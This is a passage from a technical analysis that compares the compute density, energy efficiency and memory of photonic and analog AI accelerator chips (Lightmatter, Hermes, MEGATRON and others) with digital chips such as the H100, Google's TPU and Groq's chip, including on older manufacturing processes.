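The photonic system, ADEPT, covers 706 mm², compared with 681 mm² for the digital one, and memory takes up more than 85% of both. Excluding memory and other shared parts, ADEPT's optics and converters cover 92 mm², while the digital arrays cover 70 mm².

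In a later comparison, Demirkiran found that ADEPT would deliver 13.6 to 24.8 times as many inferences per watt as H100s achieved in an industry benchmark. This compares a simulated chip with working servers, and all three networks are small enough for their weights to fit in ADEPT's on-chip memory. One of the three, BERT, uses attention matrices that change with each input. Demirkiran and colleagues rely on phase settings calculated in advance and do not explain how the mesh would handle these matrices.

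### Which assumptions change the result

The four studies differ in almost every important assumption.

| | Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Gong and colleagues | ADEPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input rate | 1 or 10 GHz | 5 GHz | 97 GHz | 10 GHz |
| Precision | 8-bit inputs and outputs, about 4-bit weights | 8 bits | 10 bits, from 5-bit products | 8-bit outputs |
| Optical area | 500 to 4,000 µm² per weight | varies by design | 862,000 µm² per modulator | about 3,000 µm² per weight |
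| Memory | none | on-chip buffers and off-chip memory | 41 MB on chip, plus off-chip | 400 MB on chip, plus off-chip |

ADEPT is the most useful simulation to vary, because it includes the most parts of the system and is still much more energy-efficient than a GPU. Its peak is 328 TOPS, or 0.46 TOPS/mm². Dividing that peak by the power it draws for ResNet-50 gives about 15 TOPS per watt. It therefore has lower compute density than the H100 but higher energy efficiency.

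On-chip memory has the largest effect on the density comparison. Removing all the optics would raise ADEPT's density only to 0.50 TOPS/mm², and a slower clock would lower it. But cutting the memory from 400 to about 23 megabytes would match the H100's density, though the H100's largest cache alone holds 50 megabytes. Memory is also the part of a photonic machine that suffers most from an older process. A megabyte takes 1.5 mm² in ADEPT at 22 nm and 0.4 mm² in LightMat-HP at 7 nm.

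The energy comparison depends on the type of phase shifter. Using heaters as the phase shifters would reverse it, because they would draw 410 watts in a core of this size and reduce ADEPT's efficiency to less than 0.8 TOPS per watt. Less efficient converters would not change the result, since adding the full 22 watts of converter power that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume would still leave ADEPT above 7 TOPS per watt.

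ADEPT avoids this with electromechanical phase shifters. Demirkiran and colleagues assume that each interferometer loses only 0.04 dB, based on a 2014 experiment. Light passes through 257 of them, for a total loss of about 10 dB. At 0.23 dB each, the total would be 59 dB, and the light needed in each input waveguide would rise from 21 milliwatts to 1.6 kilowatts. Demirkiran and colleagues put the limit for a silicon waveguide at about 30 milliwatts, which ADEPT would reach at a loss of only 0.046 dB per interferometer.

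## Measurements of complete chips, compared with GPUs

A working chip contains every converter, controller and wire it needs, so its measured speed, area and power rest on fewer assumptions than simulated figures do. Lightelligence's *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (2026) quotes a reviewer who said that optimistic extrapolation from small demonstrations is common in photonic computing. *Performance Tradeoffs of General-Purpose Digital Hardware and Application-Specific Analog Hardware* (Natalino, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared published analog and photonic devices with 15 years of GPUs and found that the devices had higher compute densities, at least in proof-of-concept demonstrations. But among the complete chips below, none with a known area matches the H100's density at similar precision when the whole die is counted.

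### Lightmatter's four-core processor

Of the photonic processors, the one Lightmatter described in 2025 has the fullest set of measurements. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reports that it combines six chips in one package. Its four photonic tensor cores each handle a 128 by 128 matrix and measure 14 by 24.96 mm, with control chips above or below them. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, report that the control logic is made on a 12 nm process.

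The processor performs 65.5 TOPS using 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light, or 0.82 TOPS per watt, compared with 2.8 for the H100. If the 78 watts don't include the electricity for the lasers, lasers with the 9% efficiency assumed earlier would draw another 18 watts.

It ran the image network ResNet, the language network BERT and a program that learns to play Atari games. Dumé says the team also used it to generate literary texts and classify film reviews. Liu and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photos in ten classes, ResNet-18 reached 97.8% of the accuracy it gets with 32-bit digital arithmetic, without retraining. If the digital version classified 95% of the photos correctly, the photonic one would classify about 93% correctly.

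Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* explains how the processor gets such results from imprecise analog parts. Besides shared exponents, the processor uses an amplifier to boost the analog sum before it reaches the ADC. A gain of 8, for example, makes the converter's steps eight times finer relative to the sum but clips any sum above an eighth of the full range, just as the narrower converter range discussed earlier would. Dedicated circuits also keep each of roughly a million photonic elements stable as the temperature changes. There are about 15 of these elements for each of the 65,536 weights, which helps to explain the size of the cores.

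### Clock speed and area per MAC

The four cores cover 1,398 mm², so their compute density is 0.047 TOPS/mm², as Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues also list. The H100's compute density is 52 times as high at 8 bits. Lightmatter counts its operations in a 16-bit format, and the H100 runs half as fast at 16 bits, which would lower the ratio to 26. The 8-bit comparison is probably fairer, because the analog multiplication itself uses fixed-point numbers of limited precision.

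The density gap, given by D = 2f/A, comes from differences in both clock rate (f) and area per MAC (A). The photonic cores perform 65,536 MACs per clock cycle, so 65.5 TOPS implies an input rate of 0.5 GHz. The photonic chips use 21,300 µm² per MAC. An H100 at about 2 GHz performs about 495,000 8-bit MACs per cycle, or one per 1,600 µm² of die area, including on-chip memory. The H100 therefore runs about four times as fast and uses about a thirteenth of the area per MAC.

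In *Silicon Photonics for Artificial Intelligence Acceleration*, a 2020 Lightmatter presentation, Ramey gave much better figures for a photonic cell and introduced an earlier chip called Mars.

| | Input rate | Area per MAC | Compute density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photonic cell, 2020 figures | 20 GHz | 2,500 µm² | 16 TOPS/mm² |
| Mars, 2020, photonic die | 1 GHz | 36,600 µm² | 0.055 TOPS/mm² |
| Four-core processor, 2025, photonic dies | 0.5 GHz | 21,300 µm² | 0.047 TOPS/mm² |
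| H100, whole die | about 2 GHz | about 1,600 µm² | 2.4 TOPS/mm² |

The 2025 processor runs at a fortieth of the speed in the 2020 figures and needs 8.5 times the area per MAC, so its compute density is about 340 times lower. The comparison isn't exact, because in 2020 Lightmatter planned to set the weights with MZIs and tiny moving waveguides, while the 2025 processor sets them with electronics.

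According to Ramey, Mars has a 150 mm² photonic die made at 90 nm and a 50 mm² electronic die made at 14 nm, and draws under 3 watts. Its photonic die has slightly higher compute density than those of its successor. In five years, Lightmatter quadrupled the size of the matrix, added three cores and made the cells smaller, but the successor's slower clock cancelled the gain in density.

The figure of 0.047 TOPS/mm² also leaves out the area of the control chips. Lightmatter says the package has 50 billion transistors in total. At the transistor density of the 16 nm P100, they would cover about 2,000 mm², which would lower the processor's computing density to roughly 0.02 TOPS/mm². An H100 has 80 billion transistors and performs 30 times as many operations per second. The photonic processor uses over 60% as many transistors as the GPU, in addition to its optics.

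Members of the team told Dumé that the architecture could grow to 512 by 512 units on a single die. On the largest die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, each unit would have about 3,300 µm² of space. At 0.5 GHz, the die would perform 262 TOPS, or 0.31 TOPS/mm², an eighth of the H100's density. Lightmatter also expects wavelength multiplexing to raise the density, but with electronic weights, each added wavelength would seem to need its own detector and weighting circuit in every unit.

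Lightmatter has built a rack of eight servers, each with room for eight photonic processors. With all 64 processors installed, the rack would perform about 4,200 TOPS, roughly equal to two H100s. Lightmatter presents the processor as a preview of future technology and says it is currently committed to optical connections between chips.

### Lightelligence, Heidelberg and Q.ANT

Lightelligence's PACE processor works on problems in which each step depends on the last. The company's *Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine* lists a 64 by 64 optical multiplier and a 1 GHz system clock. Light or darkness represents each input bit. The chip multiplies 64 bits by a matrix, compares each result with a threshold to get 64 new bits, and sends those through again until they settle. This solves Ising problems, in which the goal is to find the lowest-energy arrangement of many linked two-way switches.

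Liu and colleagues at Lightelligence report a cycle time of 3 nanoseconds and an average accuracy of 7.61 bits, using a 28 nm control chip. Each cycle contains 8,192 operations, so the speed is 2.7 TOPS with 1-bit inputs. An H100 at peak speed would need only 4 picoseconds for 8,192 operations, but a GPU can't reach its peak on such a small task because it spends most of its time starting the calculation and moving data.

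That explains the large speed advantages reported for PACE. *Lightelligence Demos Optical Compute* (Wheeler, 2022) reports a company claim of 117 times the speed of an RTX 3080, a gaming GPU, and adds that Lightelligence chose the Ising problem because it needs less software than AI does. Dumé reports 500 times the speed of the best GPU systems. Both figures measure delay on a small problem and don't apply to the throughput of an AI cluster.

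The successor to PACE is closer to an AI chip. Lightelligence's *PACE® 2* describes a plug-in card with a 128 by 128 optical matrix, 4-bit inputs and a 1 GHz clock, which gives 32 TOPS. The card's electronic chip controls the light and also contains digital multipliers rated at another 32 TOPS, so they provide half of the card's peak speed.

*Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes the Heidelberg crossbar, which fits in a rack unit and does its weighting and adding in light. Its 9 by 3 matrix processes a billion vectors a second, which amounts to 0.054 TOPS. At a projected 2.5 watts, that is 0.022 TOPS per watt. The paper compares this with 5.65 TOPS per watt for Nvidia's H200, a relative of the H100, but that is the sparse figure, and the dense one is half as high.

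A single reading from this crossbar is off by 19% on average. Averaging four readings reduces the error to 11% but cuts the speed to a quarter. With averaging, the processor recognised 98.1% of handwritten digits and 72% of a sample of 400 CIFAR-10 photos. The photo network's weights fill about 8,500 9-by-3 matrices, and rewriting the matrix takes 62 milliseconds, so loading every weight once takes about nine minutes. Meyer and colleagues attribute this delay to the control electronics rather than the optical devices.

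The German company Q.ANT announced its newest processor, the NPU Gen 2+, in November 2026. According to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, the processor performs discrete Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its frequencies, in a single optical step. In a demonstration with an AMD GPU, these transforms replaced an attention layer in a language model. In the second half of 2027, Q.ANT plans to sell systems that combine the NPU Gen 2+ with the previous generation.

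The announcement contains no figures for throughput, area or power. A TOPS figure that counted every entry in the transform's matrix would overstate the optical chip's useful speed about 200-fold. A 1,024-point transform takes about a million complex multiplications as a matrix multiplication, but a digital chip can compute it with about 5,000 by using the fast Fourier transform.

### Which area the analog chips count

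*Computing at the Edge Enabled by Indoor Photovoltaics and Ferroelectrics* (2026) lists many published densities for analog memory chips but warns that most cannot be taken at face value, because some groups divide by the area of the analog part and others by the area of the full chip.

Hermes, IBM's 14 nm phase-change chip, has 64 arrays of 256 by 256. Its advertised peak is 63.1 TOPS, at 9.76 TOPS per watt and 1.55 TOPS/mm². That density counts only the 0.635 mm² in each core that does the multiplying, or 41 mm² in all. Le Gallo and colleagues give the die as 12 by 12 mm, or 144 mm², so the density over the whole die is 0.44 TOPS/mm².

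The peak also applies to a fast mode, which handles all combinations of positive and negative inputs and weights at once. The team ran its accuracy tests in a slower, more accurate mode, which handles the combinations in four steps and performs 16.1 TOPS at 2.48 TOPS per watt. Its density over the whole die is 0.11 TOPS/mm², 22 times lower than the H100's. In this mode, Hermes classified 92.81% of CIFAR-10 photos correctly, compared with 93.67% in software. It also predicted text character by character and wrote captions for photos. A separate programmable chip carried the data from layer to layer.

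Even the figure of 2.48 TOPS per watt covers only the arrays, their input drivers and their ADCs. Le Gallo and colleagues also measured a whole layer of the image network, including digital processing and the links between cores. The layer performs about 903,000 operations in 1.5 microseconds and uses 1.51 microjoules, or 0.6 TOPS per watt. The H100's 2.8 is also a peak that real layers rarely reach, but the chips' actual energy efficiencies are clearly closer together than the headline figures are.

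Le Gallo and colleagues report that Hermes has over 15 times the throughput per area of earlier chips with several resistive-memory cores, but they count only the area that does the multiplying for Hermes and the whole chip for the others. If the whole chip is counted for Hermes too, it has about four times the throughput per area of the best earlier chip, a 40 nm phase-change chip.

*MEGATRON* (Nadalini, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer phase-change chip made at 28 nm. One 512 by 512 array performs 2.64 TOPS with 8-bit inputs and weights equivalent to 4 bits, at 57.5 TOPS per watt. The published density of 1.88 TOPS/mm² covers only the array and its converters, which take up about an eighth of the die. The rest of the die contains eight small processors, digital memory and test circuits. Over the full 11.4 mm² die, the density is 0.23 TOPS/mm².

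The chip reaches 57.5 TOPS per watt only when it processes many vectors in a row. With a single vector, the speed falls to 0.87 TOPS and the efficiency to 18.9 TOPS per watt. A language model that writes one text at a time uses this slower single-vector mode. The team tested the chip on individual operations and modelled its performance on one layer of a small language model, which would have needed a larger chip.

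### The chips side by side

The table uses the accurate mode for Hermes and the largest area available for each chip. The figures for the five chips below MEGATRON come from Le Gallo and colleagues, with the density recalculated over the whole chip.

| Chip | Process | Matrix | Input rate | Precision | TOPS | Watts | TOPS/W | Area counted | TOPS/mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter, 2025 | 12 nm control logic | four 128 × 128 | 0.5 GHz | 16-bit block format | 65.5 | 80 | 0.82 | 1,398 mm², photonic dies only | 0.047 |
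| PACE | 28 nm control chip | 64 × 64 | 0.33 GHz | 1-bit inputs | 2.7 | – | – | – | – |
| PACE 2, optical part | – | 128 × 128 | 1 GHz | 4-bit inputs | 32 | – | – | – | – |
| Heidelberg crossbar | silicon photonics | 9 × 3 | 1 GHz | 19% error per reading | 0.054 | 2.5 (projected) | 0.022 | – | – |
| Hermes | 14 nm | 64 of 256 × 256 | 1.9 MHz | 8-bit inputs, 3- to 4-bit weights | 16.1 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 144 mm², whole die | 0.11 |
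| MEGATRON | 28 nm | 512 × 512 | 5 MHz | 8-bit inputs, 4-bit weights | 2.64 | 0.05 (array) | 57.5 | 11.4 mm², whole die | 0.23 |
| NOR flash | 40 nm | 76 of 1,024 × 1,024 | 0.1 MHz | 8-bit inputs, analog weights | 16.6 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 190 mm², whole chip | 0.087 |
| Phase change | 40 nm | 8 of 256 × 1,024 | – | 8 bits | 0.48 | – | 20.5 | 18 mm², whole chip | 0.026 |
| Resistive | 22 nm | 8 of 1,024 × 512 | – | 8 bits | 0.034 | – | 15.6 | 6 mm², whole chip | 0.006 |
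| Resistive | 130 nm | 48 of 256 × 256 | – | 4-bit inputs, analog weights | 0.75 | – | 16 | 159 mm², whole chip | 0.005 |
| SRAM with capacitors | 16 nm | 16 of 1,152 × 256 | – | 4 bits | 11.8 | – | 121 | 25 mm², whole chip | 0.47 |
| H100 | 4 nm | – | about 2 GHz | 8 bits | 1,979 | 700 | 2.8 | 814 mm², whole die | 2.4 |

The 16 nm SRAM chip is the densest of the alternatives. It has a fifth of the H100's density, but it works with 4-bit numbers. Rubin reaches about 20 TOPS/mm² at 4 bits, over 40 times the SRAM chip's density. Even with 4-bit weights, MEGATRON has only about a tenth of the H100's density and a 44th of Rubin's at 8 bits.

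Some chips with very low precision do exceed 2.4 TOPS/mm². Nadalini and colleagues list Diana, a 22 nm chip with analog weights that can take only three values, at 2.88 TOPS/mm² over its whole die. To compare chips with different precisions, they convert each figure to 1-bit operations by multiplying it by the number of input bits and then by the number of weight bits. This gives 20 for Diana and would give 156 for the H100. Falcon, a 28 nm chip on the same list, reaches 49 TOPS with 1-bit numbers in its analog array, but only 1.9 TOPS when the whole system runs an image network with attention.

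The analog memory chips compare better with GPUs on energy efficiency. Most exceed the H100's 2.8 TOPS per watt, some by a wide margin. However, their figures usually leave out much of the digital work, while the H100's power includes its external memory. Both photonic processors with known power use are less efficient than the H100.

About half of these chips meet the 28 nm limit for mature nodes: PACE's control chip, MEGATRON, Falcon, the two 40 nm chips and the 130 nm chip. Hermes, the SRAM chip and Lightmatter's control logic need 12 to 16 nm processes, and Diana and one resistive chip use 22 nm. If Lightmatter's 50 billion transistors were packed at the density of the 28 nm M40, they would cover about 3,800 mm², nearly three times the area of the optics, and the processor's density would fall to about 0.013 TOPS/mm². A factory with that much 28 nm capacity could also use it to make digital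 AI chips.

### What prototypes can show about the ceiling

A prototype's density is a lower bound on what its technology can reach. Designers of prototypes add test circuits, choose low clock speeds to be safe, and often build only one array beside a full set of processors. A chip with ten MEGATRON arrays sharing the existing processors and memory would reach about 1.1 TOPS/mm², provided those parts could supply ten times as much data.

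The measurements also give an upper bound on the compute density of any chip built from a given analog array, because a chip can't be denser than its arrays. A die filled entirely with MEGATRON arrays would have about 2 TOPS/mm², still less than the H100. For Hermes in its accurate mode, the bound is 0.40 TOPS/mm². Exceeding these bounds would take a faster or smaller array.

Lightmatter's measurements don't provide a comparable bound for photonics, because the optics could run much faster than 0.5 GHz. At 10 GHz, cells of 8,200 µm² would match the H100's density, and several of the simulated designs assume both that speed and smaller cells. Power is a harder problem than density, because ADCs are much less efficient at 10 GHz than at 1 GHz. The weighting circuits in all 65,536 cells of Lightmatter's design would also have to run 20 times as fast.

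## Digital chips made on the same older processes

A comparison with the H100 shows how large a rival machine would have to be, but a builder limited to older processes would compare a photonic or analog design with the best digital chip from the same factory.

### Google's first TPU

In 2013, Google projected that three minutes of voice search per user per day would double the computing its data centres needed. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the 28 nm chip that Google made in response, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Google designed, built and installed it within 15 months.

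The TPU has a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers for 8-bit numbers, which runs at 0.7 GHz and performs 92 TOPS. Google says only that the die is at most half the size of a 662 mm² Intel processor, or 331 mm², so the density over the whole die is at least 0.28 TOPS/mm². At its rated 75 watts, the TPU delivers 1.2 TOPS per watt. It drew only 40 watts when busy, which would give 2.3 TOPS per watt at peak speed, but real programs often ran well below that speed.

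The grid is a systolic array and, like most analog arrays, it is weight-stationary. Each multiplier holds one weight, multiplies it by an input from a neighbour on one side, adds the product to a running sum, and passes the input and the sum on. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, explains that ordinary processors use most of their energy on control, memory and registers. The arithmetic uses little energy, since an 8-bit addition takes 0.03 picojoules at 45 nm. A 256 by 256 array reuses each value it fetches over 100 times, which cuts the overhead per operation more than tenfold. Digital chips can therefore get much of the benefit of fixed weights without converters.

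Nvidia's K80, a GPU from the same period as Google's TPU and also made at 28 nm, performs 2.8 TOPS at 32 bits on a 561 mm² die. The TPU ran Google's workloads 15 to 30 times as fast. Specialising a chip can therefore bring large gains even on an old process.

The TPU's weak point was its external memory, which supplied only 34 gigabytes per second. To keep all the multipliers busy, the chip had to use each weight about 1,350 times per fetch. One common network handled 200 requests at once, so it used each weight 200 times and could reach at most 15% of peak speed. Memory bandwidth limited four of the six programs that Jouppi and colleagues tested. They calculate that giving the TPU the K80's faster memory would have tripled its actual speed without changing the 28 nm process.

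### Digital chips at 12 to 14 nm

*Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020) describes a 14 nm chip from the American company Groq with four grids of 320 by 320 multipliers. 220 MiB of memory on the die feeds the multipliers at about 10 terabytes per second, and the chip has no external memory. The table compares the chip with two Nvidia GPUs, using die areas and power ratings from TechSpot.

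| Chip | Process | Die area | Peak throughput | Power | TOPS per watt | Compute density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 12 nm | 815 mm² | 125 TOPS at 16 bits | 300 W | 0.4 | 0.15 TOPS/mm² |
| T4 | 12 nm | 545 mm² | 130 TOPS at 8 bits | 70 W | 1.9 | 0.24 TOPS/mm² |
| Groq | 14 nm | 725 mm² | 820 TOPS at 8 bits | 300 W | 2.7 | 1.1 TOPS/mm² |

The T4 is slightly less dense than the 28 nm TPU, despite its newer process, because a GPU also needs area for graphics and general-purpose computing. Groq's chip has nearly half the H100's density and almost the same efficiency. These figures, like those for the other chips, are peaks. Groq's chip classified 20,400 images a second with ResNet-50, which takes about 4 billion MACs per image, so it ran at roughly a fifth of its peak speed.

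Groq's chip uses 1,770 µm² of die per MAC, and the TPU uses up to 5,050 µm², or 2.9 times as much. Transistor density rose by nearly the same factor, from 13 million per square millimetre on the 28 nm M40 to 37 million on Groq's chip. The rest of the gain in compute density came from raising the clock from 0.7 to 1 GHz.

### Memory stacked on older logic

Chinese companies are trying to fix the memory problem on older processes. In July 2026, Dongfang Suanxin, a Shanghai start-up also known as Orient Computing, announced a 14 nm digital chip called the DF1000. State funds and large Chinese technology companies back the firm, which planned to start shipping by the end of the year (Chen, 2026, *Nvidia's future challenger?*). Its head, Wei Shaojun, is also vice-president of China's semiconductor industry association (Cao, 2026, *Chinese AI chip start-up bets on 3D stacking to bypass US controls*).

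The DF1000 is rated at 520 TOPS with 16-bit floating-point numbers, or 8,320 TPP, a little over half the H100's figure. Its memory sits on top of the logic, and hybrid bonding joins the metal contacts of the two layers directly, without solder. *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that this places the contacts less than a micrometre apart and gives a bandwidth of 6.4 terabytes per second. At two bytes per weight, the chip must use each weight at least 81 times per fetch to stay busy, compared with 1,350 times for the TPU.

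The design also avoids high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside most AI GPUs. *China's Orient Computing unveils 14nm AI chip designed to bypass HBM constraints* (Li, 2026) reports that the chip's purpose is to reduce reliance on this memory and on advanced processes. Mujtaba reports that the whole supply chain is Chinese.

Dongfang Suanxin has not published the DF1000's area or power, so its density is unknown. At 16 bits, Groq's chip performs 205 TOPS, or 0.28 TOPS/mm². At that density, the DF1000's 520 TOPS would take over 1,800 mm² of logic, more than the area of two of the largest dies a lithography machine can print. The DF1000 must therefore use several dies or pack its multipliers more closely than Groq's does, and closer packing is plausible if most of its memory is in another layer.

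A second Shanghai company, Guangyu Xinchen, also stacks memory on logic, but its TC1000 chips are meant for devices outside data centres. The company says the chips have entered mass-production deployment (Hsiao, 2026, *China-based Guangyu Xinchen says 3D-stacked edge AI chip has entered mass-production deployment*). Stacked memory would also help a photonic or analog chip, but these companies put it on digital logic.

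### Energy per operation from one process to the next

A digital circuit uses energy mainly to charge its wires and transistors. Each charge takes

E = CV²

where C is the capacitance and V the supply voltage. Until the mid-2000s, each process generation cut both to about 70% of their previous values, so the energy fell to 0.7³, or about a third. Voltages have since stayed close to 1 volt, and most of the saving now comes from lower capacitance.

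Two generations separate 28 nm from 14 nm. If each cuts capacitance to 70% and the voltage falls from 0.9 to 0.8 volts overall, the energy per operation drops to 39%. The difference between two actual chips is roughly the same. At rated power, the 28 nm TPU uses 1.6 picojoules per 8-bit MAC and Groq's 14 nm chip uses 0.73, or 45% as much, though their different memory systems also affect this ratio. The H100 uses almost as much as Groq's chip, 0.71 picojoules, despite its 4 nm process, partly because its rated power includes external memory and its clock runs twice as fast.

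The choice of process affects how photonic and analog chips compare with digital ones mostly by changing the digital chips. Moving from 28 to 14 nm makes digital chips about four times as dense and halves their energy use, while optical parts stay the same size and programmable memory cells shrink little. At 65 nm, with ideal scaling and an unchanged clock, the TPU's density would fall to about 0.05 TOPS/mm², close to that of Lightmatter's photonic dies.

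### Analog arrays at equal precision

The table converts each chip's figures to 1-bit operations, as Nadalini and colleagues do. Published efficiencies for analog chips mostly cover the arrays and converters, while those for the TPU and Groq's chip cover the whole chip or card at rated power.

| Chip | Process | Bits (input × weight) | 1-bit TOPS/mm², whole chip | 1-bit TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
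| **28 nm and older** | | | | |
| TPU (digital) | 28 nm | 8 × 8 | 18 | 79 |
| MEGATRON (phase change) | 28 nm | 8 × 4 | 7 | 1,840 |
| Phase change | 40 nm | 8 × 8 | 1.7 | 1,310 |
| **12 to 16 nm** | | | | |
| Groq (digital) | 14 nm | 8 × 8 | 72 | 175 |
| Hermes (phase change) | 14 nm | 8 × 3 to 4 | 3 | 70 |
| SRAM with capacitors | 16 nm | 4 × 4 | 7.5 | 1,940 |

The digital chips have higher density in both groups, by a factor of at least 2.4 at 28 nm and nearly 10 at 12 to 16 nm. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MEGATRON because it is a test chip with one array. Its array and converters alone have a density of 60, but the TPU's multiplier grid alone, which takes up a quarter of the die, reaches about 71.

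Analog arrays are more energy-efficient than digital chips, though the advantage is smaller than it appears in the table. Hermes's efficiency fell to about a quarter once the digital work and data movement were counted. If the same happened to MEGATRON, it would still be about six times as efficient as the TPU at the TPU's rated power, or three times as efficient at the 40 watts the TPU drew when busy.

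The advantage grows when each weight is used for only one input at a time, as when a language model writes a single text. A TPU that had to fetch every weight from external memory would fall to 0.07 TOPS, because 34 gigabytes per second supply only 34 billion weights per second. Analog arrays keep their weights in place, so they avoid this limit if there are enough of them to hold the whole model. Groq's chip avoids it in the same way with digital memory, which takes up much more area per weight.

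### What a photonic chip would need to match the TPU

The formula D = 2f/A gives the area per MAC at which a photonic chip would match a digital one. For the TPU's 0.28 TOPS/mm², the condition is

A ≤ 7,200 × f

with A in square micrometres and *f* in gigahertz. Here A has to include everything on the chip, converters and memory as well as weights. If the TPU's die is smaller than 331 mm², the limit is stricter.

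| Input rate | Largest area per MAC to match the TPU (28 nm) | To match Groq's chip (14 nm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 GHz | 3,600 µm² | 890 µm² |
| 1 GHz | 7,200 µm² | 1,770 µm² |
| 5 GHz | 36,000 µm² | 8,900 µm² |
| 10 GHz | 72,000 µm² | 17,700 µm² |

Lightmatter's processor uses 21,300 µm² per MAC. To match the TPU, it would have to run at 3 GHz instead of 0.5 GHz, or at about 11 GHz if its control transistors were made at 28 nm and their area were counted too. At 10 GHz, the heater-tuned MZI from the AIM library would take up nearly all the permitted area, leaving little for converters.

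The 64 by 64 heater-tuned mesh described earlier looks much better on area, at about 9,100 µm² per MAC at 10 GHz, including lasers, modulators and converters. If such meshes replaced the TPU's multiplier grid and the other three quarters of the die stayed the same, they would need 42 mm² instead of 83 mm² to perform 92 TOPS. The die would shrink from 331 to 290 mm², making the whole chip only 14% denser.

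It would also use far more power, with the heaters and lasers drawing about 170 watts, compared with 75 for the entire TPU, and the weights would have only about 4 bits of precision. Phase-change shifters would save the heaters' power, but their higher optical loss would nearly triple the laser power, so the total would still be about 150 watts.

Hsueh and colleagues reach a more favourable result with their 45 nm microring design. They estimate that a 256 by 256 version would perform 262 TOPS at 4 bits and 2 GHz, occupy 61 mm², and draw 3.7 watts. Its density would be 4.3 TOPS/mm², 15 times the TPU's, and it would use 28 femtojoules per MAC, compared with 872 for the TPU at 40 watts.

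But the comparison is between a 4-bit photonic core with little memory and an 8-bit TPU die with 28 MiB. A 4-bit digital multiplier takes about a quarter of the area of an 8-bit one, so a 4-bit version of the TPU's multiplier grid alone could reach about 4.4 TOPS/mm². The photonic design therefore roughly matches 28 nm logic in throughput per unit area. It would probably still be more energy-efficient at equal precision, though much of the TPU's energy goes to memory and other parts that a complete photonic chip would also need.

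The design has not been built, and it depends on better light sources. Its wavelengths are at least 30 GHz apart, so 256 would span 7.7 THz, nearly twice the width of the C-band. A 128 by 128 version would just fit within the band, with only 3% lower density. The parts would also have to be tiny. In the 8 by 8 version, each input and output has about 0.0125 mm², including its share of the weights, while Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues allow 0.23 mm² at 1 GHz even without the laser.

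### Attention and latency

Digital chips can change their weights almost at once, which makes attention straightforward. Groq's chip can replace all 409,600 weights in under 40 clock cycles, or 40 nanoseconds. The TPU takes 256 cycles to load new weights, but it keeps multiplying with the old ones in the meantime. By contrast, calculating the phase settings alone for a 12 by 12 MZI mesh takes 1.5 milliseconds. Digital chips can also trade speed for precision. The TPU, for example, runs at a quarter of its normal speed when inputs and weights both have 16 bits.

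Photonics does best on latency, the delay before a single answer arrives. In a systolic array, sums pass from one multiplier to the next, so a 64 by 64 grid at the TPU's clock rate would take 127 clock cycles, or about 180 nanoseconds, to finish one vector. Lightelligence's PACE takes 3 nanoseconds for a matrix of that size, although its inputs have only 1 bit. A digital circuit built only for this task could add 64 numbers in a tree six levels deep and might also finish in a few nanoseconds, but it would need more wiring.

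A photonic core would shorten only the multiplications, but most of the delay in running a whole network comes from other steps. Groq's chip takes 49 microseconds to classify one image, during which it moves data through dozens of layers.

### How much each side could still improve

Supporters of photonics can fairly object that these comparisons match early prototypes against mature digital designs. Digital design at 28 nm does seem to have matured. Enlarging Groq's chip to match the M40's transistor density would give 0.4 TOPS/mm² at 1 GHz, or 0.28 at 0.7 GHz, and the latter equals the TPU's figure. This agreement is only modest evidence of a limit, because the designs are related and Jonathan Ross worked on both.

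Stacked memory could raise that limit. The TPU's multiplier grid reaches 1.1 TOPS/mm², four times the density of the whole die, and its data buffers occupy 37% of the area. Moving the buffers to another layer would raise the density of the remaining logic to about 0.44 TOPS/mm². Designers could also add 4-bit multipliers, as Nvidia did on its newest chips, for networks that work well enough at 4-bit precision.

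Photonic chips have more room to improve, since Hsueh and colleagues' projected density is about 90 times that of Lightmatter's photonic dies. But Lightmatter's density did not rise between 2020 and 2025, and better optics alone would not raise the clock speed. None of the large photonic processors measured so far runs faster than 1 GHz. A large core running at 5 GHz or more, with all its converters working at once, would be strong evidence that photonics can overtake 28 nm digital logic.

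## Holding a frontier model across many small arrays

The number of chips a large model needs depends on each chip's storage rather than its compute density, which determines how fast the chip multiplies. Frontier language models have around a trillion weights, and Huawei expects more. 财经网's report on the company's September conference, *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), says models are quickly approaching 10 trillion. The photonic and analog chips measured so far each hold between a few dozen and about 80 million weights.

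A designer can use enough chips to keep every weight in place, which takes a great many cells. The designer can instead use fewer chips and keep reloading the weights, which takes fast memory and cells that the chip can rewrite quickly and often.

### Enough cells for a trillion weights

The 64 arrays in Le Gallo and colleagues' Hermes chip hold about 4.2 million weights, so a model with a trillion weights would fill about 238,000 chips. It would need far fewer of the start-up TetraMem's newer 12 nm chip, the MLX300, which holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights in resistive memory (Peddie, 2026, *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*). TetraMem had only just sent the design to the factory in October 2026, so the chip's efficiency of 50 to 80 TOPS per watt is a target.

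| Chip | Process | Weights per chip | Die area per weight | Chips for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter, 2025 (photonic) | 12 nm control logic | 65,536 | 21,300 µm² | 15 million |
| MEGATRON (phase change) | 28 nm | 262,144 | 43 µm² | 3.8 million |
| Hermes (phase change) | 14 nm | 4.2 million | 34 µm² | 238,000 |
| MLX300 (resistive) | 12 nm | 64 million | – | 15,600 |
| NOR flash | 40 nm | 80 million | 2.4 µm² | 12,500 |
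| Groq (digital, 8-bit weights) | 14 nm | 231 million | 3.1 µm² | 4,300 |

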